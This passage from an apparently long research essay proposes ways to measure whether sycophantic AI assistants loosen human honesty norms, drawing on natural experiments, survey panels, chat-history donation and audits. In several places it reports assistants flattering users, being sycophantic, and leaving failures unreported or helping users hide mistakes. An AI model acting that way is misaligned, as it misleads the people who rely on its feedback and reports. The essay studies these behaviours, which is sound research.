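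OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so the update had a very large audience, but it lasted five days at most, which is too short to change a norm. In the earlier model of source weight, the more experienced user, whose weight is 0.1, would have ended the five days at 33% instead of 31% even if the update had made all ten of her daily replies dishonest instead of half of them and she had noticed every one. The real difference must have been much smaller. The update might have caused a brief reaction like that of the Italian shoppers, but researchers could have seen it only if they had been surveying people that week. There was also no clear comparison group, since the update reached ChatGPT's users almost simultaneously.

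OpenAI's A/B test before the release, which compared two versions of the product on different users, offered a better comparison. The company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and usage, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. If OpenAI assigned the versions at random, a short survey of both groups about how people give feedback would have been a small randomised experiment.

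The later retirement of GPT-4o followed much longer exposure. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users who objected (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). It permanently retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Some of them had used it for more than a year, which could be long enough to change what they considered normal. But they had chosen to keep it, and some had told OpenAI that they preferred its warmth, so they may differ from other users in how they view praise.

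The switch in August 2025 affected far more people, but it isn't clear whether it exposed them to more dishonesty or less. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that in the chat interface GPT-5 pushed back more than GPT-4o and was less sycophantic, though it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. Cheng and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5 openly approved of users' actions about twice as often as GPT-4o did. The two studies used different tests, so both may be right. To use the switch, researchers would first have to establish how the assistant's behaviour changed on the tasks people actually bring to it.

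Two studies have used the release dates of new models to look for changes among users. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) examined posts in a forum for people with AI companions before and after the GPT-5 release on 7 August 2025. It used an interrupted time series, which estimates whether a measure jumped on a given date and whether its trend changed afterward. This design has no comparison group, so another event that week could have caused any change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examined whether the diversity of ideas in heavy users' conversations changed after several GPT version updates. Diversity fell in all six versions of the analysis, but the fall was statistically significant in only two. Neither study measured how people treat each other.

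Italy's block on ChatGPT provided a comparison group. The data protection authority there banned it on 31 March 2023 and allowed it back on 28 April (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*). *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used difference-in-differences to compare programmers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain. In the first two working days of the ban, less experienced Italian programmers became about 10% more likely to produce any work on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but the effect then shrank.

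The researchers looked at only four working days after the ban, partly because Easter followed. Even the full four weeks would be too short to detect norm drift. In the simple model, with h at 0.02, four weeks of exposure moves the average by about 0.2 points, and a pause would undo no more than that. ChatGPT had also existed for only four months, so it could have changed few people's norms by much. Those whose norms had changed could still use Claude, Bard or GitHub's coding assistant, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that Italians used virtual private networks to get around the block.

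Staggered rollouts are the most promising kind of event. The petition site Change.org gave its AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this gap for a difference-in-differences analysis, estimating an overall effect and an effect for each week of access. The weekly estimates suit norm drift better, because an overall average would mix later weeks with the first ones, when little could have happened. Eleven weeks is still a short time for norms to drift, and people write petitions much less often than emails.

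A large firm or school district might take a year or two to introduce an assistant everywhere. In the simple model, a year is enough for a 2-point rise if people hold loosely to their original views and copy each other closely. No published study seems to have used such a rollout to measure honesty. Employers could make a rollout much more informative by choosing at random which offices get the assistant first, since otherwise the offices with the keenest managers are likely to go first.

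However, many staff and students will already be using their own assistants before an official one arrives, so a rollout increases exposure rather than introducing it. If it raised the share of regular users from 50% to 90%, researchers would be measuring less than half of the assistant's full effect.

### No baseline, and trends already under way

A survey that starts now can't show what people believed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Even surveys about AI from before then are rare. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares answers from 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022 with those of 1,488 in the summer of 2023. It covers whether people accept AI but has no questions about honesty among people.

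In some places, norms of honesty were already changing before assistants arrived, as World Values Survey answers from Mexico showed. If a similar trend exists somewhere now, it will continue during any survey that starts in 2027. Difference-in-differences can remove such a trend only if it affects exposed and unexposed places equally. It may not, because cities, for example, may have both faster-changing norms and more AI users.

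Researchers can use archives to study how people behaved in 2021, though it is too late to survey what they believed then. Charities and universities have kept old appeals and press releases, and the studies these describe are still available. Coders could compare the documents with the studies and count how often writers changed "may help" to "helps" in each year since 2015, which would show the trend for several years before assistants arrived. A rise after 2022 could simply mean that people were having assistants write for them, but checking unscripted talks about the same studies would partly solve this problem, as podcasts did in research on the word "delve".

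### Survey answers that AI helped to write

Some answers to long-running surveys may now come from AI. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completed surveys by itself and gave answers that looked coherent and human. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a person. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that he overstates the case and confuses several risks.

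The evidence so far suggests that few survey responses come entirely from programs. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of 13 survey providers. At 12 of them, a detection tool flagged less than 1% of about 4,800 responses. At the other, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, it flagged about 16% of 400. The survey company Prolific built the tool and funded the study, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool. The flagged answers were poor, while chatbots that the researchers tried did better than people on nearly every measure, so older, cruder programs probably wrote the flagged answers.

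Some people ask a chatbot for help with surveys. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of participants said they had used AI for open-ended questions. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed such help directly, using chat histories and Prolific records donated by 408 weekly ChatGPT users who took surveys and other studies on Prolific. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and this share didn't detectably rise between December 2022 and February 2026. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Most of these workers also used other AI services, which the researchers couldn't see, so the true share of AI-assisted submissions may be higher.

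Suppose AI-written answers about how common flattery is differ from people's own by 20 points. If AI wrote 1% of the answers, the average would move by only 0.2 points. If it wrote 10%, the average would move by 2 points, as much as a year of drift in the loosely anchored population. Researchers could then mistake a change in who wrote the answers for a change in human norms.

Comparing places wouldn't necessarily remove this error. Sehgal and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to use it when taking part in a study, so AI-written answers would be most common where exposure is highest. Restricting a survey to ratings and multiple-choice questions wouldn't help much, because about half of the assisted submissions involved such questions. Researchers could interview part of the sample in person in each round and check whether those answers change in the same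 way as the rest. They could also look for patterns across all of a person's answers, which *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* found can reveal AI use.

### A standing panel

A standing panel, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly, would address several of these difficulties. Researchers could survey about 5,000 people in 500 workplaces and schools twice a year for at least ten years. Recruiting whole groups would let them compare places and see whether norms in some of them shift abruptly.

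Each time, panel members would say how common and how acceptable a dozen specific acts are among their colleagues, and whether they object to these acts themselves. They would also answer the randomised study's questions about queueing and, once a year, complete one of its honesty tasks. The wording of the questions must stay the same, because new wording can change the answers even if people's views haven't changed. Replacing a tenth of the members each year would show whether answering repeatedly affects people, since new and long-standing members in the same workplace should otherwise give similar answers.

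If guesses vary as much as the previous section assumed, a panel of this size could detect a change of about 1 point in the average belief between one survey and the next. Finding the cause is harder, because a comparison between the more and less exposed halves of the panel could detect only a difference of about 2 points or more, and even the less exposed half will have had a good deal of exposure.

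Several patterns together would make a convincing case that assistants caused the drift. Beliefs about people's honesty would change after a workplace adopted assistants and not before, and would change more where the assistants were less honest. Views on unrelated norms, such as queueing, would stay the same. Beliefs would change most among people in their first job. The strongest evidence would be a reversal, in which beliefs started to recover after an update made assistants more honest. The lack of a reversal wouldn't rule out assistants as the cause, though, because beliefs that had passed a tipping point could stay changed even after the update.

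Researchers would also need to know what members' assistants told them. Members could donate their chat histories, as people have done in several projects. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected histories and survey answers from 300 people, who obtained their records through the right of access in European data protection law. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) recruited people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who used ChatGPT's export feature. A program on each participant's device removed names and email addresses before the researchers received any data.

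Asking people about their own use is no substitute for examining their chat histories. In a separate survey by Sehgal and colleagues, 11% of people admitted to ever having used AI on a Prolific study. The researchers gave other people a list of statements, with or without one about using AI, and asked only how many were true, so that nobody had to reveal a particular answer. Comparing the two versions gave an estimate of 14%, not significantly higher than 11%. But the donated histories showed that 68% of those weekly users had used AI on a study. About 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly, so if these weekly users resembled the donors, the true figure for everyone surveyed would be at least 43%. Many people may have forgotten asking a chatbot a single quick question, and hiding individual answers can't correct for that.

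The Center for Humane Technology points out that people who are eager to share their transcripts may not represent the public. Of 767 people who had donated chat histories to an earlier study, only 425 later agreed to share their Prolific records as well. People whose assistants help them hide mistakes have a particular reason to refuse. A panel could at least compare donors' answers with those of members who declined to donate. Office transcripts also contain clients' and colleagues' details, so a program on the user's own device could count flattering replies and unreported failures and send researchers only the totals.

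Finally, someone must keep measuring how honest the assistants are. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that GPT-5, tested through OpenAI's programming interface in October 2025, showed more desirable than undesirable behaviour. An earlier test in August had found about ten times more undesirable than desirable behaviour in a model with the same name. An annual audit would have missed this reversal, and a monthly one could have missed the five days of extra flattery in April.

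Auditors could send the randomised study's weekly test requests to every popular assistant, through the apps that ordinary people use, and keep every reply. If they use an AI model to grade the replies and later have to replace it, they can have the new model regrade the old replies to check that a change in scores doesn't come from the change of grader.

### What companies would have to share

Outsiders can run the surveys and the audits, but only AI companies have some of the information. OpenAI's *Data download and methodology* is part of a public dataset on how many people use ChatGPT, where they live, and whether they use it for work. Researchers can use it to help estimate how much people use assistants in each region, but not how honest those assistants are with them. Mitchell and colleagues note that companies keep most records of real conversations private.

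A panel would need the following from them:

- A dated list of every change to an assistant's model or standing instructions, including which countries and types of account received it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch, as well as the emergency change that Sunday night.
- The results of A/B tests, and a way to invite the people in them to answer the panel's questions. Companies already assign versions to different users, so this would cost them little. The most useful step would be to leave some users on the older version for several months.
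- A simple way to donate chat histories. CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) proposed that companies build one. CSMaP's *Beyond Red Teaming*, from a research centre at New York University, argues that easier donation produces more representative samples, because people give up when they have to follow many steps.
- Continued access to retired models, so that auditors can put new questions to the versions that people used in the past.

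European law may give researchers some of the data they need to detect drift. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. OpenAI must comply with the additional duties by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). These include assessing the risks of its service, undergoing an independent audit at least once a year, and giving approved researchers access to data.

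*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that these duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. They might not cover feedback on a draft or a report on a merged list. Researchers can demand data only to study "systemic risks", which the law defines to include illegal content, harm to civic debate and elections, and harm to physical or mental health. The law doesn't list a gradual loosening of honesty at work, so researchers would have to persuade regulators that it contributes to one of the listed harms, or rely on companies to share the data voluntarily.
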